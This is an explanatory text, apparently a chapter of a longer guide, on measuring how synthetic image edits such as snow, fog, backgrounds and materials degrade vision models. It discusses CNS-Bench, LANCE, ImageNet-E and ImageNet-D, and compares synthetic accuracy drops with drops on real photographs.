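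In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) use braking distance to set the boundary between near and distant pedestrians. For a car at 30 km/h, they put the boundary at 22 metres, including processing time and a safety margin. An adult at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in their street photographs. They also found that the usual test subset, which selects pedestrians by height and visibility in the labelled boxes, can leave out somebody standing directly in front of the car. Their calculation uses a friction coefficient of 0.3. Halving it for a slippery road moves the boundary to 34 metres, so a test with added snow should count more pedestrians as near than the same test on clear images.

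The effect of an edit often depends on distance. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that detectors' confidence in pedestrians fell with distance in simulated fog, and fell further as the fog thickened. The detectors also performed poorly on children. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) reports that camera detectors miss distant pedestrians more often than lidar detectors do. According to *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), detectors also miss people more often when they are seen from the side or are standing with their legs together, as they might while waiting at a crossing.

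Results by class can differ just as much. In the real-weather tests by Mahin and colleagues, bad weather lowered scores most for buses and least for cars. But cars made up about 69% of the labelled objects at night and buses only 2%, so a score pooled over all objects would barely reflect the result for buses. That result is also uncertain, because it rests on only 57 buses at night and 23 in fog. The study's formula for the drop also counts any improvement as zero. With so few objects, this removes chance gains but keeps chance losses, which makes the average drop look larger.

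An object detector can also make several kinds of error. Feifel and colleagues distinguish boxes that are the wrong size or slightly misplaced from "ghost" detections, which have no connection to any pedestrian. A misplaced box still indicates that somebody is there, while a ghost may make the car brake unnecessarily. If a snow edit added ghosts without hiding any pedestrians, a test that counted only misses would show no harm.

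Errors are most dangerous when the model is confident. Suppose the car acts on an answer only if the model's confidence is at least 0.8, and otherwise slows down. If 70 of the 90 broken answers fall below 0.8, the car acts on 20 new errors. With another model that has the same accuracy drop, it might act on 80. Snow can also lower the model's confidence in correct answers, which makes the car slow down more often even if accuracy hasn't changed.

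To measure how much an edit harms a model, the tester should save the answer and confidence for every image, because totals are not enough. Wei and colleagues give an example with two images, both classified correctly at first, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. After the edit, one answer is still correct at 0.6 and the other is wrong at 0.8. If the system accepts answers at 0.8 but rejects them at 0.6, the harm depends on which image became the error. If it was the first, a correct answer that the system had accepted has turned into an accepted mistake. If it was the second, the system had already rejected the original answer. The totals are the same in both cases, because one answer breaks and the other does not.

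Mahin and colleagues used the expected calibration error to check how well detectors' confidence matched their accuracy. This measure groups detections by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share that were right. If boxes with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time in snow, that group has a gap of 20 points. The YOLO detectors had the lowest calibration error of the designs tested. However, the measure covers only the boxes a detector draws, so a pedestrian who gets no box does not affect it.

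### Adjustable severity in CNS-Bench

A single accuracy drop for "snow" also leaves out how the harm grows as the snow gets heavier. A severity curve shows this by plotting accuracy, or its drop, against the strength of the edit. Rule-based filters and fog models have a numerical setting for strength, but editors that work from written instructions usually don't. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) added such a setting to the image generator Stable Diffusion.

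Their method uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small matrices to a network's existing weights. For a matrix of 1,000 × 1,000 weights, the addition might be the product of a 1,000 × 4 matrix and a 4 × 1,000 one, so training has to set 8,000 numbers instead of a million. A LoRA slider multiplies the addition by an adjustable scale s:

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

Here θ is the generator's original weights, θ_LoRA is the trained addition, and θ* is the weights used to make the image. At s = 0 the generator is unchanged. During training, the modified network receives only a class name, such as "red fox", and learns to match the sum of the original network's noise estimates for "red fox" and for "red fox in heavy snow". The addition therefore moves the image from the plain class toward the snowy one, and a larger s moves it further.

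The researchers trained 1,400 sliders, one for each pairing of 100 ImageNet classes with 14 shifts, which took about 2,000 hours of processor time. Six of the shifts are snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm. The other eight are styles, such as cartoon, painting and pencil sketch, which matter little for cars or factory cameras. To make the unshifted images resemble ImageNet, the team used textual inversion, as Vendrow and colleagues had done. They switched each slider on only for the last 75% of the noise-removal steps, after the early steps had set the layout.

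For every class and shift, the team started from 50 random seeds and generated images at s = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Images with the same seed show, for example, much the same fox in increasing amounts of snow. The image at s = 0 serves as the original in each pair, although it is also generated. Comparing against it controls for any harm common to all of the generator's images, but not for damage that the slider itself causes at high settings. After filtering, 192,168 images remained, 32,028 at each scale, and the team ran more than 40 classifiers on them.

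The scale has no physical unit, and turning it up does not always produce more snow. Raising s by 0.5 increased CLIP's measure of how well the image matched the shift in only 73% of cases. In a user study, people could clearly identify the shift in 24% of images at s = 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. Most classifiers lost only about one point of accuracy by s = 1, but some of this apparent robustness must come from images in which the shift is hardly visible.

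### Failure points and relative corruption error

For a single series of images, Dünkel and colleagues define the failure point as the lowest scale at which the classifier f no longer gives the correct class c:

failure point = min { s : f(X(s)) ≠ c }

X(s) is the image at scale s. If the images are half a unit apart, a failure point of 1.5 means that the classifier was right at 1 and wrong at 1.5. The distribution of failure points over many series shows whether a model's accuracy falls gradually or suddenly as the scale increases. Failures in snow were spread over the scales, while most failures in the cartoon style came at around 1.5. One reason may be that ImageNet has a "comic book" class, which the classifier becomes more likely to predict once the drawing style is strong enough.

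A model that fails at one severity may succeed at a higher one. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for robot-control models, reports the success rate of a model called AVA-VLA at three severities. As the camera shook harder, success fell from 63% to 56.5% and then to 27%. As distraction from other objects became more severe, success fell from 67.5% to 66% but then rose to 70.5%. Such reversals are more likely for a single image than for an average. A tester should therefore run every severity instead of stopping at the first error, and should not treat a failure point as a safe limit.

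To compare models with one number, Dünkel and colleagues use the relative corruption error, which comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. If E(s) is a model's error rate at scale s, the value for one shift is

relative corruption error = Σ [E(s) − E(0)] for the model / Σ [E(s) − E(0)] for AlexNet

The score compares the rise in a model's errors with the rise for AlexNet, an early image classifier. If a model's errors rise by 1, 4, 8 and 15 points at the four highest scales, the sum is 28. If AlexNet's sum is 40, the model's result on that shift is 28 / 40 = 0.70. The final score is the average over the 14 shifts, and lower is better. Among models of similar size trained on the same data, VMamba scored 0.574, the transformer DeiT3 0.610, ConvNeXt 0.686, ResNet-152 0.790 and an older vision transformer (ViT) 0.926.

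The team also concluded that self-supervised training, which uses images without labels, helps more than a larger labelled dataset. The results for two of the three self-supervised methods support this, but the third, MAE, scored 0.732, slightly worse than the 0.722 of the model trained on more labelled data.

### Rankings that depend on severity

The ranking of models changed with severity for some shifts. In the painting style, the older ViT lost less accuracy than the other architectures at a low scale but more than they did at high scales. In the cartoon style, the order stayed the same throughout. The results for individual models in *CNS-Bench*, averaged over all 14 shifts, also contain some crossings:

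| Model | s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 2.5 | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% | 0.686 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 91% | 91% | 89% | 87% | 82% | 0.524 |
| CLIP ViT-L (336 pixels) | 88% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 83% | 0.274 |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% | 0.945 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 81% | 80% | 78% | 74% | 67% | 0.587 |

ConvNeXt-B is the most accurate of the five models at s = 0 but only the third most accurate at s = 2.5. A buyer whose cameras rarely operate in severe conditions might still prefer it. In the last two rows, CLIP ResNet-50 has a much better relative corruption error than ResNet-50 but is less accurate at every scale. Among the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested, too, the model that lost less accuracy was not the more accurate one.

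Some of the smaller ranking changes could be due to chance. Dünkel and colleagues gave two models the same rank if their one-sigma intervals overlapped, which is a lenient standard for declaring a difference. All the models ran on the same images, so a paired test on the images that only one of the two models got right would have been better. However, they also found ranking changes when they applied ImageNet-C's contrast filter at seven strengths. That filter doesn't use an image generator, so a flaw in Stable Diffusion cannot explain every ranking change.

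### How the filter changes the result

A strong slider setting can turn the fox into something else, so CNS-Bench discards any image that fails at least two of four checks. Two checks use CLIP to compare the image with a caption, which names only the class in one check and both the class and the shift in the other. The other two compare the image's features with those of the unshifted image, one using CLIP and the other DINOv2.

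The researchers tested the filter on images that people had labelled, with two annotators for each difficult case. It removed 88% of the images that no longer showed the class, compared with 90% for a filter that used only CLIP's caption check. But it wrongly removed 12% of the valid images, while the CLIP-only filter removed 36%.

These false removals matter because they tend to affect difficult images. Suppose 700 of 1,000 valid snowy images are easy and 300 are hard. A classifier is right on 95% of the easy images and 45% of the hard ones, so its true accuracy is 80%. Suppose also that two-thirds of the images each filter wrongly discards are hard. The CLIP-only filter removes 360 images, 240 of them hard, and accuracy on the rest is about 90%. The better filter removes 120, 80 of them hard, and accuracy on the rest is 82.5%. The classifier is the same in both cases, but with the CLIP-only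 filter its measured error rate is about 10%, half the true rate of 20%.

Dünkel and colleagues saw this effect with ResNet-50. Its measured drop was too large without filtering, because some images no longer showed their class, and too small after CLIP-only filtering. Their own filter gave a curve close to the one based on human labels. In a final check of 300 benchmark images, people judged 3 (1%) to be out of class, though with a sample of this size the true share could be nearly 3%.

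The filter could still bias the results. The team used a series only if the images at all scales passed, which keeps the comparison paired but also drops a whole series of fox images if only the most severe one fails. Of the 420,000 images they generated, 46% remained. They did not use filters trained on ImageNet, to avoid favouring classifiers trained on it, but their filter uses CLIP and DINOv2, and models of both kinds are among the classifiers tested. The filter keeps images that are still similar to the unshifted ones according to these two networks, which may partly explain why CLIP and DINOv2 models do so well in the table.

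### Comparison with real weather photographs

Dünkel and colleagues also compared their generated weather with OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs that includes objects in bad weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's 8,627 training images, then tested it on the real weather photographs and on generated images of the same ten kinds of object, with slider scales up to 3. OOD-CV labels the real weather photographs only as "weather", so they used CLIP to sort them into snow, rain and fog.

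The classifier was right on 70.3% of 273 real snow photographs, 66.2% of 74 rain photographs and 62.5% of 24 fog photographs. On the generated images, its accuracy stayed at around 95% up to a scale of 1.5 and began to fall at 2, but remained above its accuracy on the real photographs even at the highest scales. Fog was the hardest condition in both sets, but 24 real photographs are weak evidence for that order, since the true accuracy in real fog could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 79%.

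The researchers argue that the real photographs differ in more than the weather. Some are noisy or unusually small, and some show only part of the object. The generated images differ less in these other ways, so they should produce a smaller drop. This is plausible, and their example photographs support it. But the generated images may also be too easy, for instance because the generator draws typical, clearly visible objects or because its snow hides less than real snow does. Testing the classifier on real clear-weather photographs with the same noise, size and framing as the bad-weather ones would help separate these explanations. If the classifier were right on only 72% of them, weather would account for very little of the gap.

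## Searching for failures with background and material edits

In a fixed test, the tester chooses images without regard to the model's answers, so the failure rate estimates how often the model fails on images of that kind. A search uses the model's answers to decide which images to make next or which to keep. It is meant to find failures, including ones nobody thought to put in a test plan, and the share of failures among its images depends largely on how well the search works.

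In *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022) ran an early search for failures in a classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier was right on 97% of its test images. They took an average image of each digit from an image generator, found which of the generator's internal settings most reduced the classifier's confidence, and changed one of those settings until confidence in the right digit fell to 50%. This produced a failure for every digit and showed which distortions cause failures, such as noise or a partly hidden stroke. The number of failures doesn't measure the classifier's accuracy, because the procedure keeps changing each image until it produces a failure.

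The same problem arises with backgrounds. Suppose a detector misses 1% of crates against each of 49 backgrounds and 60% against a 50th, a mirrored wall. A fixed test with the same number of images for each background would give a miss rate of 2.2%. A search might find the mirrored wall early, use it in most of its remaining edits, and end with failures in half of its images. If mirrored walls appear behind one crate in a thousand in use, the detector misses about 1.06% of crates. The useful result of the search is the discovery that the detector often fails against mirrored walls, which the team can now investigate.

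### Cues that come with the object

Backgrounds are a productive place to search because objects in training photographs tend to appear in the same surroundings, and a model can learn the surroundings along with the object. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, found that the vision-language model Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. In pictures without a hydrant, the model reported one about seven times as often when the picture showed a street as when it was chosen at random.

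Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, used a fixed test to measure how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto 1,137 backgrounds whose original objects they had removed. They ranked how closely each object and background were related using the internal weights of ten classifiers, in which similar classes have similar weights. Across 35 models, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least related pairings than on the most related. Six of the models, when given only the backgrounds, still identified the missing object 13.3% of the time from 1,000 possible classes.

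The decline remained after the researchers allowed for the object's size and position and for the visible edges that pasting can leave. They warn against counting the gap between the original photographs and the most closely related pairings as part of the decline, because pasting may cause some of that gap. The decline did not appear in the same form when they ranked the pairings by dictionary relations between words. With some backgrounds, mostly human-made scenes, accuracy was higher for less related objects. A tester therefore can't find the worst background just by picking the one that looks oddest to a person.

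The background can also help one model and hurt another. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026), masking out the background raised the share of objects LLaVA recognised from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%.

Unusual materials and textures can also mislead a model that has learned an object's usual surface better than its shape. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows CLIP labelling a freckled spatula as a measuring cup and a painted ladle as a mixing bowl. CLIP also labelled a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket. There is less evidence for materials than for backgrounds, and much of it comes from images that the researchers selected because they were difficult.

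### LANCE, step by step

In *LANCE* (2023), Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues automated both the choice of edits and the editing. A captioning model first describes a photograph, for example as a woman wearing a seat belt in the back seat of a car. A language model, trained on about 600 examples written by GPT-3.5, then changes one element of the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background, or the type of picture (from "photo" to "painting", for instance). The software discards a new caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the photograph's label, here "seat belt", because editing the labeled object could change the right answer.

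Next, Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match the new caption, reusing its attention maps to hold the rest of the scene in place. A new background needs more freedom than a new colour, so the software tries several amounts of reuse. It checks the results by comparing two changes in CLIP's embeddings:

agreement = cosine of the angle between E(edited image) − E(original image) and E(new caption) − E(old caption)

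If the caption changes from "car" to "bus", the image's embedding should move in roughly the same direction as the caption's. The software keeps an image only if this agreement is high enough and the image fits the new caption better than the old one.

It then runs the classifier on the original and edited images and compares its predictions and confidence. It groups similar word changes within a class and ranks the groups by how much the classifier's confidence in the correct class changed. Only this ranking uses the classifier's predictions to select anything, so the average accuracy on the edited images comes from a fixed test, while the top-ranked groups come from a search.

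Prabhu and colleagues used 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on context and produced 781 edited images. For comparison, they replaced random words in the captions.

| Classifier | Original | Reconstructed without a change | Random word changed | LANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
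| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

The reconstructed images, which serve as a control, barely reduced accuracy. The drops of 4 to 8 points may still be overestimates. Fifteen people looked at 50 of the edited images and judged the original label plausible in 95% of cases. If the classifier's answers on the other 5% were all errors, ResNet-50's accuracy on the valid images would be 74.0 / 0.95 = 77.9%, a drop of 2 points instead of 6. This correction is rough because the sample is small. The mix of classes also changed, since the edited set has 125 swimming caps and only 14 keyboard space bars.

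Background edits changed the classifiers' confidence most, followed by changes in the type of picture. These two kinds of edit also had the lowest share of plausible labels, 93% each, though the human study included only ten images of each kind. Reviewers rated the background edits the least successful, partly because the editor sometimes altered the wrong region. The confidence ranking counts changes in either direction, so it includes edits that helped. For example, removing the snow from a playground raised ResNet-50's confidence in "horizontal bar" from 14% to 68%.

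The clearest class-level bias concerned seat belts. Changing a car to a bus altered ResNet-50's confidence in "seat belt" by 31 points on average, even though the type of vehicle was barely visible. In one photograph, confidence fell from 96% to 20%. This may be because most seat belts in the training photographs were in cars.

When the editor replaced the huskies pulling a dog sled with schnauzers, ResNet-50 classified the image as "schnauzer" instead of "dog sled". This result is harder to interpret because the edited image did contain schnauzers. The model may have learned to associate dog sleds with huskies, but its answer is wrong only because ImageNet assigns one label per image.

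### ImageNet-E: fixed edits and guided ones

Li and colleagues chose most of their changes in advance. They made 47,872 edited images from 4,352 animal photographs by changing the background or the animal's size, position or direction. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the models.

| Change | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control edit | 2.0 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
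| Simpler background | 7.3 | 3.8 | 11.6 |
| More complex background | 13.4 | 4.9 | 15.3 |
| Random background | 13.3 | 6.0 | 20.1 |
| Background guided towards errors | 29.9 | 16.5 | 36.1 |
| Animal as large as possible | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Animal reduced to 5% of the image | 21.3 | 9.5 | 25.3 |
| Random position | 26.5 | 12.4 | 28.9 |
| Random direction | 25.1 | 13.0 | 21.6 |

Most of the drop in the position figures comes from the animals' small size, because Li and colleagues moved only animals they had already shrunk to 5% of the image. Moving the animal added only 3 to 5 points to the drop for these models.

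The guided backgrounds show how much a search can change the result. The researchers had steered the diffusion model towards more visual detail to make the complex backgrounds, but for the guided ones they used an adversarial goal, steering it towards backgrounds that make a classifier fail. With the same photographs and editor, ResNet-50's drop more than doubled and ConvNeXt-B's more than tripled.

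The search also reversed some comparisons between models. EfficientNet-B0 lost less accuracy than ResNet-50 on the complex backgrounds (10.7 points compared with 13.4) but more on the guided ones (34.9 compared with 29.9). The complex or random backgrounds are more relevant to a buyer who expects ordinary clutter, and the guided ones are more relevant if somebody might arrange a scene to fool the system.

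### ImageNet-D and the images that models already fail

Zhang and colleagues generated their images first, then searched them for failures. They combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, using prompts such as "A backpack made of leather". Stable Diffusion generated each image from scratch, so there are no pairs of original and edited images.

A large CLIP model correctly classified 96% of these pictures with unusual backgrounds and 94% of those with unusual textures or materials, compared with 75% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. As with CNS-Bench, accuracy may be high because the generator produced easy examples.

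To make the test harder, the researchers kept only pictures that four models all got wrong. Three were versions of CLIP, including the one that had done well on the full set, and the fourth was a ResNet-50. People then removed pictures in which the object was unrecognisable or the quality was poor. This left 4,835 images, of which 3,764 varied the background, 498 the texture and 573 the material.

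According to its abstract, ImageNet-D reduces accuracy "by up to 60%", a figure that the results show is in percentage points. The accuracy of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, fell from 72.1% on ImageNet to 12.0% on ImageNet-D, a drop of 60.1 points, or 83% of its original accuracy. A CLIP model that the researchers had not used for selection fell from 68.0% to 21.9%.

These scores don't show how often unusual backgrounds or materials cause failures, because models tend to fail on the same images. Zhang and colleagues' own comparison makes the effect of selection clear. They applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, with no new backgrounds or materials, and accuracy was even lower:

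| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Selected ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

The researchers present this as evidence that failures on synthetic images carry over to new models about as well as failures on real photographs do. That is a fair reading, but the result also means that selection alone can produce a drop this large. Mislabelled photographs could account for part of the low scores on the selected ImageNet set. The size of the drop also depends on how many models the researchers used to select images. Accuracy on the remaining images kept falling as they added models, though more slowly after four.

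The scores for LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 aren't comparable with the classifiers' scores either. These models chose between two answers, the right one and the wrong one that CLIP ranked highest, so random guessing would score 50%. LLaVA scored 36% on the images with unusual materials, so it usually chose CLIP's wrong answer.

### Newer searches

SEFAR, the concept-tree search of Mozumder and colleagues, uses the failures it finds to choose the next edits. For each requirement, it starts with 100 images on which the model behaves correctly, and an image editor makes ten versions of each for every feature under test. A vision-language model then describes how the versions that cause failures differ from their originals. SEFAR groups similar descriptions, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and the most common ones become the next features to edit. This led it to test teal vehicles, although teal was not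 on the original list.

In the earlier example, where the car must not accelerate towards a close vehicle, making that vehicle green led to failures in 39.7% of the edited images. The rate was 11.3% for blue and 10.5% for trucks. For green trucks it was 25.5%, so the effects of colour and type were not additive.

Background edits caused more failures. The model should accelerate at a green light with no vehicle close ahead, but it did so in only 36.3% of images with an edited background. Changing the lighting alone caused failures in 19.2%. Invalid edits can't explain most of this, because an automatic check found that 84% of the images with edited backgrounds still met the requirement's conditions. But the model might slow down for any image that looks unfamiliar, which would also explain why background edits caused no failures when the correct response was not to accelerate. A control edit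 would help show whether the model is responding to unfamiliarity or to the background itself.

Mozumder and colleagues report that 16.3% of the tests across their experiments exposed a weakness. This figure doesn't measure how often failures would occur in use, because the team left out several combinations of requirement and feature that produced no failures, and the later rounds concentrated on features that had already caused failures.

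Hosseini and colleagues search real photographs instead of editing them. They use GPT-4 to list up to 32 things that often appear with an object, and an object detector to rank photographs of the object by how clearly each of these cues is present. The software then compares the model's accuracy on the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and reports the cue with the largest gap. For Qwen3.5, a vision-language model from February 2026, accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes averaged 97.0% with the strongest cue and 83.3% without it. On COCO, another image collection, the averages were 96.9% and 86.4%. Newer models evidently still depend on context. Telling three older models which cue might mislead them did not shrink the gap much.

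Reporting only the largest gap exaggerates its size. Suppose a model recognises 95% of the objects whatever else is in the picture, and the software compares 50 photographs with 50 others for each of 20 cues. The largest gap would average about 8 points by chance, or somewhat less if the cues share many photographs. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that the effects are statistically significant, but the gaps they report are probably still too large. To avoid this, a tester can use half of the photographs to find the cue with the largest gap, then measure that cue's gap on the other half.

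Other tools make the search more efficient. *VLTest* (2026) changes both the picture and the question, and before it runs the model under test, it discards changes that would probably alter the right answer. *Differences That Matter* (2025) trains a model to propose edits and questions that expose failures. Its success rate depends on how good the trained model is at finding failures as well as on the weaknesses of the model under test, so the rate is even less suitable as an estimate of how often the tested model fails in use.

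### Confirming a suspected cause

When a search suggests that a classifier fails to recognise seat belts in buses, the bus may not be the cause. The editor might have blurred the belt, or the failures might be the worst few of many random results. To check this, the tester should start with new photographs not used in the search and change only the suspected factor, here the vehicle's interior, using a mask to protect the belt. The tester should also repaint the interior as a different car's. If this lowers accuracy just as much, the bus is not the cause.

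The tester can then try the reverse edit, turning real bus interiors into car interiors. If buses cause the failures, this should raise accuracy, whereas damage from the editor lowers accuracy in both directions. Suppose accuracy falls by 18 points when cars become buses and rises by 10 when buses become cars. If the two effects add and are the same size in both directions, the change of vehicle accounts for (18 + 10) / 2 = 14 points and the editor for (18 − 10) / 2 = 4. If accuracy falls by about the same amount in both directions, there is little evidence that buses cause the failures.

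Repeating the edits with a second editor helps rule out a flaw specific to the first. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) compares results from FLUX.1 Kontext Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. If one editor produces a 14-point drop and the other a 3-point drop, someone should look through both sets of images before reporting either figure. Agreement between editors is weaker evidence if they were trained on similar images, because both might share a flaw, such as drawing bus seats with the belt partly hidden.

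The last step is to look for real photographs of seat belts in buses and cars, or to take some, as Vendrow and colleagues did with their plates. If accuracy is 90% in cars and 70% in buses, about 60 photographs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two sets should be as similar as possible in lighting, framing and the visible size of the belt. If the classifier does equally well on both, the original finding is probably an editing artefact, unless the real photographs are easier in some other way.

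## Testing whether a synthetic drop predicts a real one

A few real photographs of seat belts in buses can confirm a single suspected failure. To use edited images in place of real ones, a tester needs more general evidence that models which lose accuracy on the edits also lose it under the real condition. Testing one model isn't enough, because if a detector loses 9 points in edited fog and 20 in real fog, the edit may be too mild for every detector or only for this one. The tester therefore needs to measure both drops for several models.

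### Comparing two sets of drops

The models should differ in design or training, because near-identical copies differ mostly by chance. The tester runs each model on the original–edited pairs to measure its synthetic drop. Measuring the real drop requires a real shifted set, such as photographs taken in fog, and clear photographs for comparison. Foggy and clear photographs rarely form exact pairs because the traffic changes between them, although a factory can photograph the same part under two lamps. Without pairs, the tester matches the two sets as groups, with the same cameras and the same mix of classes and object sizes. The tester should also fix the severity of the edit before looking at the real results. Dünkel and colleagues found that rankings can change with severity, so a tester who tries five strengths may find one that agrees with the real ranking by luck.

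Here are invented results for four models, in percentage points:

| Model | Drop on edited images | Drop on real images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| C | 9 | 20 | 11 |
| D | 12 | 25 | 13 |

Every model gets worse on both the edited images and the real ones, and the two sets of drops rank the models in the same order. The sizes of the drops differ by an average of (6 + 7 + 11 + 13) / 4 = 9.25 points. A buyer could use the edited images to choose the model that loses least, but not to forecast how much a model will lose. For model D in fog, the drop is 12 points on edited images and 25 on real ones.

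Kendall's tau measures agreement in ranking by counting pairs of models:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

All six pairs agree here, so tau is 1. If the real drops of B and C were swapped, tau would be (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Spearman's rank correlation has the same purpose but compares the ranks themselves. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and is 0.997 for these models. Doubling every real drop would leave all three measures unchanged, so they can't show whether the synthetic drops are the right size. Conversely, synthetic drops of 18, 17, 16 and 15 points against real drops of 15, 16, 17 and 18 have an average error of only 2 points, but the ranking is reversed.

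Some ranking errors matter more than others. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey of video generators used to test robots, describes a measure called rank violation, which weights each error by the real difference between the two models. For each model i, the tester finds the largest real difference from any model j that the synthetic test puts in the wrong order with it, then averages over the n models:

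mean maximum rank violation = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, counting only pairs in the wrong order

R is the real result. If the edited images reversed the order of only A and B, the violation would be (3 + 3 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1.5 points. Reversing only B and C would give 3.5 points, because their real results are further apart.

Four models are too few for much confidence, since a random ranking would exactly match the real one 1 time in 24. The real drops are also uncertain. With 400 clear and 400 foggy photographs, and accuracies of 90% and 80%, the 95% interval around the 10-point drop is about ±5 points. Differences between models are usually more certain because all the models run on the same photographs.

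If the edits understate every drop by a similar factor, the tester can correct for it. A straight line through models A, B and C gives

real drop ≈ 1.5 + 2.03 × synthetic drop

which predicts a drop of 25.8 points for D, close to the actual 25. Leaving one model out in this way tests the correction on a model that did not help to set it. The model left out should be as unlike the others as possible. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a robot controller may misrank a new one that moves into different situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

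When the two drops differ, the tester can look for the cause in what the model relies on. *C-DFF* (2026) compares how much a driving model relies on each kind of object or surface in real frames and in their synthetic counterparts. But a difference in drops doesn't always matter. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* suggests asking whether the gap between simulated and real conditions would change the test's conclusion. In the example above, the error of 9.25 points would affect a decision about whether to allow model A in fog at all, but not a decision to buy it.

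### Allowing for ordinary accuracy

More accurate models usually do better on both the edited and the real images, so scores on the two sets can correlate closely even if the edit has nothing to do with the real condition. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, developed a way to remove this effect and used it to compare 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions.

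Their measure, effective robustness, is the difference between a model's accuracy on the shifted images and the accuracy one would expect from its ordinary score:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test images, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted ones, and β is the expected accuracy on the shifted ones. In the paper's example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. If ordinary models usually fall from 80% to 69% and from 90% to 81%, the first model has an effective robustness of +6 points and the second has −5. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the shifted images, so a buyer should look at both effective robustness and accuracy on the shifted images.

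Taori and colleagues found β by fitting a line to the two accuracies of the 78 models with no special training for robustness. They first converted each accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to 67%. Ordinary accuracy explained almost all the variation in these models' accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by the same procedure as the original test set. A synthetic test is therefore useful for comparing such models only if it predicts the real result better than their ordinary accuracy does.

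The researchers then calculated each remaining model's effective robustness on the synthetic and natural shifts, and correlated the two across models. The natural shifts include ObjectNet, which has household objects photographed from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. They also include still frames from video clips, where a model is scored either on one chosen frame or on the worst frame near it.

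| Synthetic shift | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video, chosen frame | Video, worst nearby frame | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Snow | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |
| Average of all corruptions | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |

No synthetic shift correlated highly with all the natural ones. The negative correlation for fog probably comes from models trained on tiny pixel changes designed to fool them. This training made the models steadier from one video frame to the next but less robust to a loss of contrast, which is the main effect of fog.

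Some correlations depended on whether the corrupted images were saved to disk or created in memory. The figures above are for saved images. When the brightness was changed in memory instead, the correlation with ObjectNet fell from 0.48 to 0.11. The saved images in ImageNet-C are also JPEG-compressed, and this additional change may explain part of the difference.

Accounting for a model's accuracy on unedited images can change the conclusion. An earlier study reported correlations near 0.95 between steadiness across video frames and accuracy under changes of colour and brightness. Taori and colleagues made this adjustment and found correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.5, although they also used more carefully cleaned videos. One of their models, trained on images with altered colour saturation, lost 1% under that corruption, compared with 12% for an ordinary model. On the video frames, it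 lost 18% and the ordinary model lost 19%.

These results show that a score averaged over many corruptions is a poor measure of general robustness. They don't show that edited fog fails to predict real fog, because none of the natural sets consists of foggy photographs. The low correlations with ImageNetV2 may also be partly due to chance, since the models' effective robustness on that set mostly lies between −1.4 and +2.1 points, which leaves little real variation to predict.

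### Choosing a broader set of corruptions

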